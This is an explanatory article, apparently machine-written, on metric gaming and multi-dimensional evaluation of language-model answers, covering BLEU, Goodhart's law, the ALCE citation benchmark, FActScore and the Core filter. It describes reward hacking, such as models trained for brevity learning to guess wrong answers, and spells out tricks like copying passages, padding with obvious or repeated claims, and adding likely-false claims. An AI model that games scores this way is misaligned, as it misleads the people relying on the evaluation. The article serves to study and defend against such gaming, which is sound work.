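# Metric gaming and multi-dimensional evaluation of language model answers

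## What it means to game a score

Metric gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. An early example comes from *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published in 2002. They proposed grading a translation by counting how many of its words and short phrases also occur in human translations of the same sentence. To show why naive counting would fail, they made up a terrible translation that repeats the word "the" seven times. One of the human translations was "The cat is on the mat." Since "the" occurs in that sentence, all seven words count as matches, and the made-up translation's word precision, the share of its words that find a match, is 7/7.

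Their repair was to clip the counts. A word earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one human translation, and "the" occurs twice in the sentence about the cat, so the score drops to 2/7. Clipping leaves another hole, though. The two-word candidate "the cat" still has a precision of 2/2. BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, which is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the human translation and $e^{1-r/c}$ when it is shorter, with $c$ the candidate's length and $r$ the human one's. For "the cat" against six words that comes to $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. (BLEU works out the penalty over a whole test set, but the arithmetic is the same.)

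### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The number of words a translation shares with a reference translation is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. Proxies are unavoidable because no formula directly computes "a good translation" or "a helpful answer", and they usually work well. A high score is not in itself a sign of gaming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sensibly instructs its grader not to count an answer as a hack if it really does the task, even if the answer is mediocre or happens to satisfy the metric.

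Problems start when people try to change the proxy itself. Charles Goodhart, an economist and former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, made this point in a paper on British monetary policy after 1971. He wrote it for a 1975 conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his wording, that a pattern that holds in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In monetary policy, the pattern collapses because financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes, so a regulator who relies on one type will soon be relying on the wrong one. The most quoted version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is Marilyn Strathern's,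 which McIntyre traces to a 1997 article on auditing British universities.

Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law is catchier than Goodhart's own, but it is too strong. BLEU, with clipping and a brevity penalty, remained somewhat useful even after it became a target for the whole field of machine translation. How badly a proxy fails depends on how hard people optimize for it and what methods they use.

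### Three routes to a gamed score

The most obvious way to game a score is to write a trick on purpose. The BLEU paper used one such trick, seven repetitions of "the", as a warning. A contestant on a public leaderboard could write a similar one to win. Designed tricks are convenient for research because their author knows exactly what is wrong with them.

Selection can inflate a score without any bad intent. A developer generates many answers, or builds many systems, and keeps whichever scores best. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus random error, so the top scorer is probably both good and lucky. Suppose that quality and error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates will then score about 3.5 on average, and only half of that is quality. The selected candidate is still better than the average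 one, which has a quality of 0, but the score overstates the gain by a factor of two.

Selecting by a score can do more harm when its errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this case, treating the score as the sum of the goal and an error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers, so a stricter cutoff gives worse results. The error can also be systematic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a learned scoring model that favors longer answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its score yields longer answers that are no better.

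On the third route, the model finds the trick during training, without a person's help. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number (the reward) for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored higher. The trainer specifies the reward but not the behaviour. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Language models can do it crudely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that they often learn to output nonsensical text unless the training also penalises them for drifting too far from the model they started as.

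Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained small language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both goals are reasonable, and short correct solutions exist. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a model trained only for correctness used 205 tokens and gave the correct answer, 4. The same model trained on the sum of the two rewards replied in eight tokens, with no working and the wrong answer, 1, in an answer template.

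Responses from a larger model, Qwen3-4B, shrank to nine tokens on average. It solved 22.0% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone. No one had told the model to guess, but guessing earns the brevity reward every time and the correctness reward occasionally, while a real solution is long and sometimes wrong.

### When two rankings disagree

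Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Call a way of behaving a policy, written $\pi$; for a language model, that is its way of answering questions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy earns under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ the average under the true objective. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

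$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, the proxy ranks the two policies in one order and the true objective ranks them in the other.

Two invented answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn show how a proxy can reverse a ranking. The proxy here is the share of an answer's statements that their cited source supports. One answer copies a single sentence from an encyclopedia, "Leaves are the main site of photosynthesis in most plants," and cites the encyclopedia. The other explains in four statements that shorter days set off the change, that the green pigment chlorophyll breaks down, that yellow pigments then show through, and that cold nights make for brighter reds. It has good sources for the first three statements and none for the last. The copied sentence scores 1/1 and the explanation 3/4, although readers would prefer the explanation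 because it answers the question. On this proxy, a model that always copies would therefore beat a model that always explains, and someone would have to read the answers to notice the problem.

An incomplete proxy can be unsafe, depending on what it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it can never rank a worse outcome above a better one. If it rewards only the attic, it can, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner gets one clean room instead of two. Roughly, leaving things out is harmless as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in, which is a demanding condition for answers to open questions.

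Their main theorem is stricter. Over the set of all policies that may choose at random between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This doesn't prove that evaluation is hopeless, because a proxy counts as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere among the possible policies, however unlikely a given training run is to find it. For any finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward exist.

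*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined hacking using a different threshold. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and counts a result as hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If correctness is the only goal, the Qwen3-4B model that learned to guess would not count, because it had solved only 0.076 of the problems before training and solved more afterward. But it did far worse than the same model trained without the brevity reward, which is the comparison a developer would care about.

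### Precision, recall and the harmonic mean

Precision and recall recur in almost every measure of answer quality. Both come from information retrieval, the study of finding relevant documents in a collection. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returned. In an example from University of Cambridge lecture slides, a collection of 1,000,120 documents contains 80 relevant ones. A search returns 60 documents, of which 20 are relevant, so precision is 20/60, or 0.33, and recall is 20/80, or 0.25.

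Each is easy to game alone. A search that returns the entire collection has a recall of 100 per cent, and one that returns a single safe document will usually have perfect precision. Averaging the two in the ordinary way does not help much: returning everything has a precision of about 0.0001, and the plain average with a recall of 1 is still 0.5, which beats the honest search. The usual remedy is the harmonic mean, known as F1:

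$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. The honest search gets 0.29, and returning everything gets about 0.0002.

The same arithmetic applies to answers split into claims, short statements that a checker can verify one at a time. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and claim recall is the share of the expected claims that the answer contains. If a good account of autumn leaves should make six claims, and the explanation above makes three of them plus one unsupported claim, its factual precision is 3/4, its claim recall is 3/6 and its F1 is 0.6.

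### The machinery of answer evaluation

Many question-answering systems use retrieval, in which a search step finds passages relevant to the question and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. A citation links a statement in the answer to one of the passages. The cited passage may not support the statement, and checking this by hand is slow, so evaluators often use an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text, if true, establishes that another is true.

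To assess qualities that are hard to count, evaluators use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. The judge often works from a rubric, a checklist of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), each criterion has a weight, the judge marks it as met or unmet, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two criteria, with weights 3 and 1, an answer that meets only the first scores 0.75. Developers use such scores to compare finished models and, increasingly, as the reward in training.

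A judge's score is also a proxy for answer quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A typical bias is favoring long answers. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but a model can learn to exploit a bias during training.

Detecting this requires a second judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three stronger models from different companies regrade the answers and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is. *Rubric Dropout* explains that if the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training judge rather than to answer better. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would raise every score equally, so it could not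 cause this divergence. Both papers add that the stronger judges are not ground truth either.

### Why evaluators score several dimensions

One defence against gaming is to measure the same quality a second way. Another is to measure a different quality, because a trick that easily raises one score usually sacrifices something that another score measures. The table compares the two answers about autumn leaves with two more invented answers. One is a single well-sourced sentence saying that chlorophyll breaks down. The other is a list of twenty guesses without citations. The evidence supports only six of the guesses, which happen to be the expected claims. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited sources fully support.

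| Answer | Citation recall | Factual precision | Claim recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence, off the point | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/6 | 0 |
| One correct sentence | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/6 | 0.29 |
| Twenty guesses | 0/20 | 6/20 | 6/6 | 0.46 |
| Four-statement explanation | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 0.60 |

The explanation does not rank first in any of the three basic columns, while each of the others ranks first, or ties for first, in at least one. Comparing the scores across a row reveals the tricks. A dimension is a separately scored aspect of an answer. The 2023 ALCE benchmark, for example, has separate scores for fluency, correctness and citation quality.

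A second score exposes a trick only if the trick lowers that score, and two judges that both favour long answers will both reward padding. How scores are combined matters as much as what they measure, because merging them can hide a problem that the separate scores reveal. Li and colleagues scored every response for correctness and brevity, and anyone watching the correctness score would have noticed the guessing immediately. But training used only the sum of the two scores, which kept rising.

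## Scoring fluency, correctness and citations together: the ALCE benchmark

ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) deliberately scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that the three scores together keep a system from exploiting shortcuts. They then devised two such shortcuts and tested them on the benchmark.

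When ALCE was introduced, Bing Chat and Perplexity already answered questions with links to web pages. Researchers mostly judged such answers by hand, which was expensive and hard to repeat, so groups could not easily compare their systems. ALCE replaced the human judges with automatic measures and gave every system the same questions and collections of text.

### The task and the questions

A system receives a question $q$ and a collection of passages $\mathcal{D}$. It must search the collection, write an answer made up of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and cite a list $\mathcal{C}_i$ of at most three passages for each statement $s_i$. Every sentence counts as a statement. This is a simplification, since a sentence like "I'm happy to help" needs no source, but Gao and colleagues observed that almost all the sentences their models wrote contained information that needed one.

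Each passage is 100 words long, whereas Bing Chat cited entire web pages, so a reader may have had to read a lot to check one sentence. A model can also take in more passages at once when they are short, which mattered in 2023, when the main ChatGPT model could handle only about 4,000 tokens.

The questions come from three existing datasets, with 1,000 drawn at random from each.

| Dataset | Example question | Typical human answer | Collection to search |
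|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | When did the US break away from England? | 65 words | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
| QAMPARI | Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? | A list of 13 items | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
| ELI5 | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | 131 words | Sphere, 899 million passages |

ASQA questions are ambiguous. For example, a complete answer to when the United States became independent covers both 1776, when it declared independence, and 1783, when it signed the Treaty of Paris. The answers to QAMPARI questions are lists whose items are scattered over many passages. ELI5 takes its name and its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask how and why things happen. It is paired with Sphere, a filtered copy of part of the web. Gao and colleagues removed all Reddit pages from Sphere so that a system cannot look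 up the original thread.

### Fluency and correctness

ALCE measures fluency with MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of machine-written texts resembles a set of human-written ones. Gao and colleagues use it mainly as a sanity check, requiring only that a system's score be high enough, without naming a cutoff, because most large models write fluently and MAUVE is very sensitive to length and style. They cut every text to 100 words before computing the score because they found the results unstable beyond that length. QAMPARI has no fluency score, since its answers are lists.

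Correctness in ALCE is a proxy for how informative and useful an answer is. Gao and colleagues found usefulness hard to measure automatically, so they compare the answer with a reference instead. Each dataset needs its own method of comparison.

ASQA comes with a list of short answers to each question, including alternative forms of the same answer. Exact-match recall is the share of those short answers that appear word for word in the system's text. If the list for the question about American independence contained two dates, July 2, 1776 and September 3, 1783, an answer that gave only the 1783 date would score 1/2.

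For QAMPARI, precision is the share of items in the system's list that are also on the reference list. Recall is normally the share of items on the reference list that are also in the system's list. Someone who asks for Gong Li's films may be content with a few, so ALCE uses recall-5, which counts recall as complete once the answer has five correct items.

ELI5 has no short answers to match, so Gao and colleagues used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to turn each human answer into three short claims. They then used TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, to check whether the system's answer implies each claim. Claim recall is the share of these claims that the answer implies.

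In a manual check of 120 generated claims, 112 were judged relevant and faithful to the human answer. TRUE's verdicts matched human ones on 80.0% of 120 answer-claim pairs. That 20% error rate is high for a measure on which ChatGPT scores 12.0 out of 100.

A faithful claim can also be irrelevant to the question. In one of the worked examples that Gao and colleagues wrote for text-davinci-003, the question is what causes bipolar disorder. The claims are that the disorder brings extreme mood swings, that genetics could be a major cause, and that the swings can last from days to months. Only the claim about genetics answers the question, so an answer that covered only the causes, however thoroughly, would score 1/3.

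ALCE measures correctness on ASQA and ELI5 by recall alone, so an extra false sentence doesn't lower the correctness score. It can lower only the citation scores.

### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE uses TRUE again for citation recall, the share of fully supported statements. Write $\phi(p, h)$ for the model's verdict, which is 1 if text $p$ establishes statement $h$ and 0 otherwise. A statement $s_i$ then has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and

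$$\phi(\text{concat}(\mathcal{C}_i), s_i) = 1,$$

where concat joins all the cited passages into one text. Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's score is the average over its statements.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the statement they are attached to. ALCE calls a citation $c_{i,j}$ irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

(a) the passage alone does not support the statement: $\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 0$;

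(b) the other cited passages support it without this one: $\phi(\text{concat}(\mathcal{C}_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 1$.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The rule doesn't require the smallest possible set of sources. If two passages each support the whole statement, neither meets condition (a), so both count as precise. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this redundancy because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

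Suppose a statement about autumn leaves cites three passages: "Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn, and cold nights make for brighter reds [2][4][5]." Passage [4] covers the chlorophyll, passage [5] covers the cold nights, and passage [2] is about pruning. Joined together, the three support the statement, so its recall is 1 and the precision check can begin. (Had they not supported it, all three citations would have scored 0.)

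Passage [2] does not support the statement on its own, and [4] and [5] together support it without [2]. Both conditions hold, so [2] is irrelevant. Passage [4] does not support the whole statement on its own, but without it the statement is no longer supported, because neither [2] nor [5] mentions chlorophyll. Condition (b) therefore fails, and [4] counts as precise. Passage [5] counts as precise for the same reason, so the statement's citation precision is 2/3.

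If the passage about pruning is replaced with one that also reports the breakdown of chlorophyll, precision drops to 1/3, even though a human reader would call the change an improvement because all three sources now bear on the statement. Under the rule, [2] is still irrelevant because [4] and [5] suffice without it, and [4] becomes irrelevant too because [2] and [5] now suffice.

Gao and colleagues knew that their rule penalizes partial support, although their discussion of [2][4][5] covers only the penalty for [2]. TRUE can only detect whether a text supports the full statement. They tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but the results were poor. In their human evaluation, people agreed with the rule on 66.1% of the citations it marked as irrelevant.

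If a statement cites only one passage, removing that passage leaves nothing to support the statement, so condition (b) cannot hold and the citation's precision equals the statement's recall. Citation precision therefore adds no information about a system that always cites exactly one passage per statement, as both of the cheats below do.

### The cheating test

Both cheats copy from the passage that the search step ranks first and cite it. One copies the whole passage, and the other copies only its first two sentences. Gao and colleagues ran both on ASQA and compared them with ChatGPT, which received the top five passages, two worked examples and an instruction to cite its sources.

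| System | Fluency (MAUVE) | Correctness (exact-match recall) | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Whole top passage, citing itself | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of that passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

Both cheats have almost perfect citation scores, as expected for copied text. The two-sentence copy scores slightly higher than ChatGPT on fluency, but it contains fewer than half as many of the expected answers, so its correctness score is much lower. The whole-passage copy gets less than a third of ChatGPT's fluency score.

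The correctness score does little to penalize an answer that simply copies a whole retrieved passage. The copied passage scores only 5.3 points below ChatGPT, and it beats Vicuna-13B, an openly available model that scored 31.9 when Gao and colleagues gave it three passages. Its correctness depends entirely on which answers the search step finds, so a better search would raise its score. Gao and colleagues also used the answer key to pick out especially good passages, and a single passage chosen this way contains 63.8% of the expected short answers. A real system couldn't use the answer key, but the figure shows how far copying could outscore ChatGPT if retrieval became good enough.

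Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, tested a cheat that returned all the retrieved passages as the answer to each ASQA question. It scored 50.6 on correctness and 98.2 on citation recall, against 39.9 and 84.1 for the system they had trained to answer properly. The cheat would have looked better on those two measures alone, but on MAUVE, which measures fluency, it scored 11.8 and the trained system scored 80.1.

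Gao and colleagues attribute the copied passage's low fluency score to its length, since it is much longer than a human answer. Length is probably only part of the reason, because when Aly and colleagues cut the copied text to 100 tokens, slightly fewer than the average reference answer's 113, its MAUVE score was still only 16.2. Encyclopedia text also differs from an answer in style, and cutting it after a fixed number of tokens may end it mid-sentence.

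### Answering from memory

Both cheats do extremely well on the citation scores, so neither shows what those scores are for. The evidence comes from one of the ordinary systems that Gao and colleagues tested, in which ChatGPT answers from memory and a program then attaches to each statement the best-matching passage from the top 100 search results. The table compares this system with ChatGPT answering from five passages.

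| Dataset and correctness measure | Correctness, from passages | Correctness, from memory | Citation recall, from passages | Citation recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, exact-match recall | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI, recall-5 | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5, claim recall | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

Correctness alone would favor the system without sources on two of the three datasets. On ELI5, its claim recall is about 50% higher. But its citations fully support fewer than one statement in six, so a reader who followed them would usually not find the evidence. Its answers look as well sourced as the others, which arguably makes them worse than answers with no citations.

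Gao and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. Irrelevant passages distracted the model. When it answered without any passages, it often made correct statements that resembled nothing in the search results, so the program had no suitable passage to attach as a citation. Poor retrieval probably contributed on ELI5, where the top five passages contain only 9.6% of the expected claims. On QAMPARI, the model wrote much longer lists from memory, averaging 17 items instead of five, and its precision was only slightly lower, at 19.8 against 20.8.

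Citation quality also has to be measured separately because readers do not necessarily notice it. Gao and colleagues asked people to rate how helpful and informative answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. On ELI5, the three systems they compared averaged between 3.5 and 3.6. People also judged the same systems' citations and found that they supported 50.8% of ChatGPT's statements but only 13.4% of Vicuna-13B's.

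### A copied passage under ROUGE-L

The choice of measure within a dimension matters too. Before ALCE, researchers usually scored ELI5 answers with ROUGE-L, which rewards shared wording, as BLEU does. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a human reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Gao and colleagues copied the top-ranked passage as the answer to each ELI5 question and compared ROUGE-L with claim recall.

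The copied passage scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, close to ChatGPT's 20.6 and above the 16.2 scored by LLaMA-13B, an early open model. Its claim recall was only 3.0, compared with 12.0 for ChatGPT and 3.9 for LLaMA-13B. ROUGE-L also barely changed when ChatGPT's answers improved. With five passages chosen using the answer key, ChatGPT's claim recall rose from 12.0 to 21.3, but its ROUGE-L rose only from 20.6 to 21.2.

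This is good evidence against ROUGE-L, but weaker evidence that claim recall resists copying. The copied passage did badly because the search on ELI5 is poor and its first result rarely contains the answer. A single passage chosen with the answer key contains 25.3% of the expected claims, more than twice the share in ChatGPT's answers when it used ordinary search results. As on ASQA, copying scores badly on correctness only when the search results are poor.

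### How much the test proves

The cheating test shows that using all three scores can catch two cheats that would have ranked above ChatGPT on citation scores alone. Without the fluency score, a copy of the whole passage would pass; without correctness, a two-sentence copy would; and without citation quality, answers from memory would.

But Gao and colleagues wrote both cheats by hand, fixed them in advance and ran them on a single dataset. They called the evaluation robust to shortcuts, which is too strong a claim for this evidence. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, they compared three policies, and the lack of a misleading ranking among three is little evidence about the policies that training might reach. Both cheats are also naive, since neither uses the question after the search or does anything to raise the score on which it does badly.

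An optimizer would try to do well on fluency, correctness and citations at once. Of the two cheats, copying two sentences gives good fluency but poor correctness, and copying the whole passage gives the reverse. A program might do well on all three scores by searching several passages for the sentences most likely to contain an expected answer and joining them smoothly. It is hard to say whether that would still be a cheat, because a careful selection of quotations can be a useful answer or just a list of dates and names that happens to contain the right strings. Exact-match recall would give both the same score.

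Even a weak optimizer can make a score less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. Human raters also saw an improvement, but it was smaller than the gain in the automatic score.

Fluency is the weakest part of the defence against gaming, but it is the only part that clearly caught the whole copied passage. Gao and colleagues list MAUVE's instability among the benchmark's limitations. Vicuna-13B's fluency on ELI5 averaged 58.2 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.1. A version of ChatGPT with a longer input window scored 26.6 on ELI5 when given ten passages, although its answers were not an attempt to game the metric. The copied passage's score of 20.8 stands out on ASQA, where every system in the main comparison scored above 50, but a similar score on ELI5 might look like an ordinary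 bad result.

### What later work did with ALCE

The 2023 model scores are now dated, but they show how rarely one system did best on every measure. Giving ChatGPT summaries of ten passages instead of five full passages raised its ASQA correctness from 40.4 to 43.3 but lowered its citation recall from 73.6 to 68.9. With the same five full passages, GPT-4 scored 0.9 points higher than ChatGPT on correctness and 5.1 points lower on citation recall.

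Researchers still use the benchmark, although those models are now outdated. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that had reused it. *FineRef* (2026) reports fluency, correctness and a combined citation score on ASQA and ELI5, and lists the old ChatGPT and GPT-4 results beside its own.

Many users of ALCE evaluate only some of its three dimensions, however, and they usually drop fluency. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) evaluates correctness and citation quality, and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) concentrates on the same two. Dropping fluency is understandable, because MAUVE is erratic and current models write well, but it removes the score that exposed the copied passage as a cheat. On the remaining two dimensions, copying the passage loses 5.3 points of correctness and gains 25.8 points of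 citation recall.

There is better support for keeping correctness and citations apart. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, a benchmark for models with long inputs, used ALCE's ASQA and QAMPARI questions as one of its tasks and evaluated 59 models. Correct answers and valid citations did not correlate strongly, so one score cannot stand in for the other. (HELMET nevertheless reports their average, without fluency.)

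Other researchers have changed the measures. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that include more than text, and omits exact-match precision as unsuitable for long answers. *ALiiCE* (2024) scores citations placed inside a sentence. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), it splits the sentence into separate claims and checks the citations of each. The survey also reports a proposal to replace the entailment model with a large language model as judge. The choice of rule can change the score considerably. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on ASQA with both ALCE's citation measures and a revised version. Citation precision was 51.87 under ALCE's rule and 67.57 under the revised one.

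Tests on newer answers have also raised doubts about how well these measures match human opinion. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of citations in 1,200 answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and smaller versions of both. In the 1,000 answers set aside for testing automatic measures, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with ALCE-style citation recall and 0.17 with citation precision. The low figures partly reflect a broader idea of a good citation, because the raters also considered whether a source was credible or redundant, which ALCE's human judges did not.

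Training a model on the metrics tests the defence hardest. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used correctness, citation recall and citation precision as rewards to train a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model's citation recall on ASQA was 77.65 with all three rewards and 49.51 with the correctness reward alone. When trained only on correctness, it wrote longer answers that contained slightly more of the expected facts. Huang and colleagues did not reward fluency, and they left MAUVE out of their main analysis because Gao and colleagues had shown that it was not always reliable.

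## Measuring correctness without rewarding silence, padding or guessing

ALCE mostly scores correctness by looking for the contents of a reference in the answer. Claim-by-claim checking instead looks for evidence for each statement in the answer. This needs no reference answer, so it suits biographies, medical explanations and other long texts that people could write well in many ways.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

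The best-known version is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. A language model splits the answer into claims that each carry one piece of information. For each claim, a search step fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a second model uses them to judge whether the claim is true. The score is the share of claims judged true, which is the answer's factual precision, as Chiang and Lee (2024) explain in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*.

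Later tools follow the same steps but carry them out differently. SAFE (2024) splits answers into claims using the same instructions as FActScore, with some added preprocessing, and checks the claims against web search results (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *CORE*, 2024). VeriScore (2024) considers only verifiable claims, which leaves out opinions and advice.

All three have the same weakness as precision. They give 100% both to an answer that makes one safe claim and to an answer that makes fifty true ones.

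### Counting up to K

F1@K repairs this by adding a form of recall. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $T$ the total number of claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims that the evaluator regards as complete. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and the score is 0 if no claim has support. The table works through three invented answers with $K = 20$.

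| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A long answer with errors | 18 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Twenty true claims, off the point | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The one-claim answer now correctly ranks last, despite its perfect precision. But the off-topic answer gets full marks. If someone asks why leaves change color, an answer with twenty true statements about the history of Paris scores perfectly, because F1@K counts supported claims regardless of topic. ALCE's recall-5 has a similar cap but counts only items on a reference list, so this answer would get no credit. F1@K doesn't use a reference list, so relevance has to be checked separately.

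F1@K also has a less obvious flaw. As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

Adding one more claim that has a probability $q$ of being true raises the expected score whenever $q > S/(T+K)$, which is exactly half the current score. This threshold is 36% for the long answer with errors and just under 5% for the one-claim answer. A model trained on F1@K would therefore gain by adding claims that are more likely to be false than true.

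Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise any further. Wild guesses then no longer raise the score, but claims that are certain to be true still do. For example, adding 20 trivial truths to an answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 makes it 40 out of 50 and raises the score from 0.80 to 0.89.

### Repeated and obvious claims

Jiang and colleagues identify two tricks for this kind of padding: stating things that are true of almost anyone, and rephrasing whichever fact is most likely to be right. In their simplest example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision.

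To test how well the tricks work, Jiang and colleagues wrote sample biographies of five people in each of the two bad styles. They had a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, generate many more, then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, to write that way whenever someone asks for a biography. The repetitive style also included listing alternatives for uncertain facts. The table gives the factual precision of the resulting biographies, in percent, with and without Core, the filter they propose.

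| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4 | 5.35 |

Without Core, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral when it states the obvious. Repetition doesn't help GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Stating the obvious still raises the score when claims are checked against the web instead of Wikipedia. Under SAFE, Mistral's obvious biographies score 84.8% and its ordinary ones 61.7%.

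Core works between the splitting step and the verification step. It chooses a subset of the claims, with $x_i = 1$ if claim $i$ is in and $x_i = 0$ if it is out, so as to

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

The constraint removes duplicates. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot," so at most one of them can count. Another constraint requires a set share of the chosen claims to follow from their source sentences, because the splitting model sometimes gets a claim wrong.

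The weight $w_i$ measures how informative a claim is. The evaluator, or a language model, first lists stock statements that are true of nearly every subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A trained model then estimates how probable the claim is given each of these statements, and the weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. A small deduction makes the weight negative for claims that follow from the stock statements, so Core leaves them out. In the Biden example, the ten copies entail one another, so Core could keep at most one, and it drops that one too because it is a stock statement.

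In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in good biographies false, then appended more and more filler. The ordinary FActScore of these damaged texts rose above that of the clean originals. With Core, their score stayed roughly level and never exceeded that of the originals.

These are strong results against the two tricks that Core was built to stop. Jiang and colleagues note that other tricks may get through and that the quality of the entailment models limits the filter. They tested whether scores behaved as they wanted a good metric to behave, but didn't compare the scores with human ratings of the same texts. Core addresses padding but not silence, because an answer with one informative true claim still has a precision of 100%. An evaluator who uses Core therefore still needs some measure of recall.

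### True claims about different people

An answer can be false even when every claim in it is true, informative and on the subject. Chiang and Lee asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both claims, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

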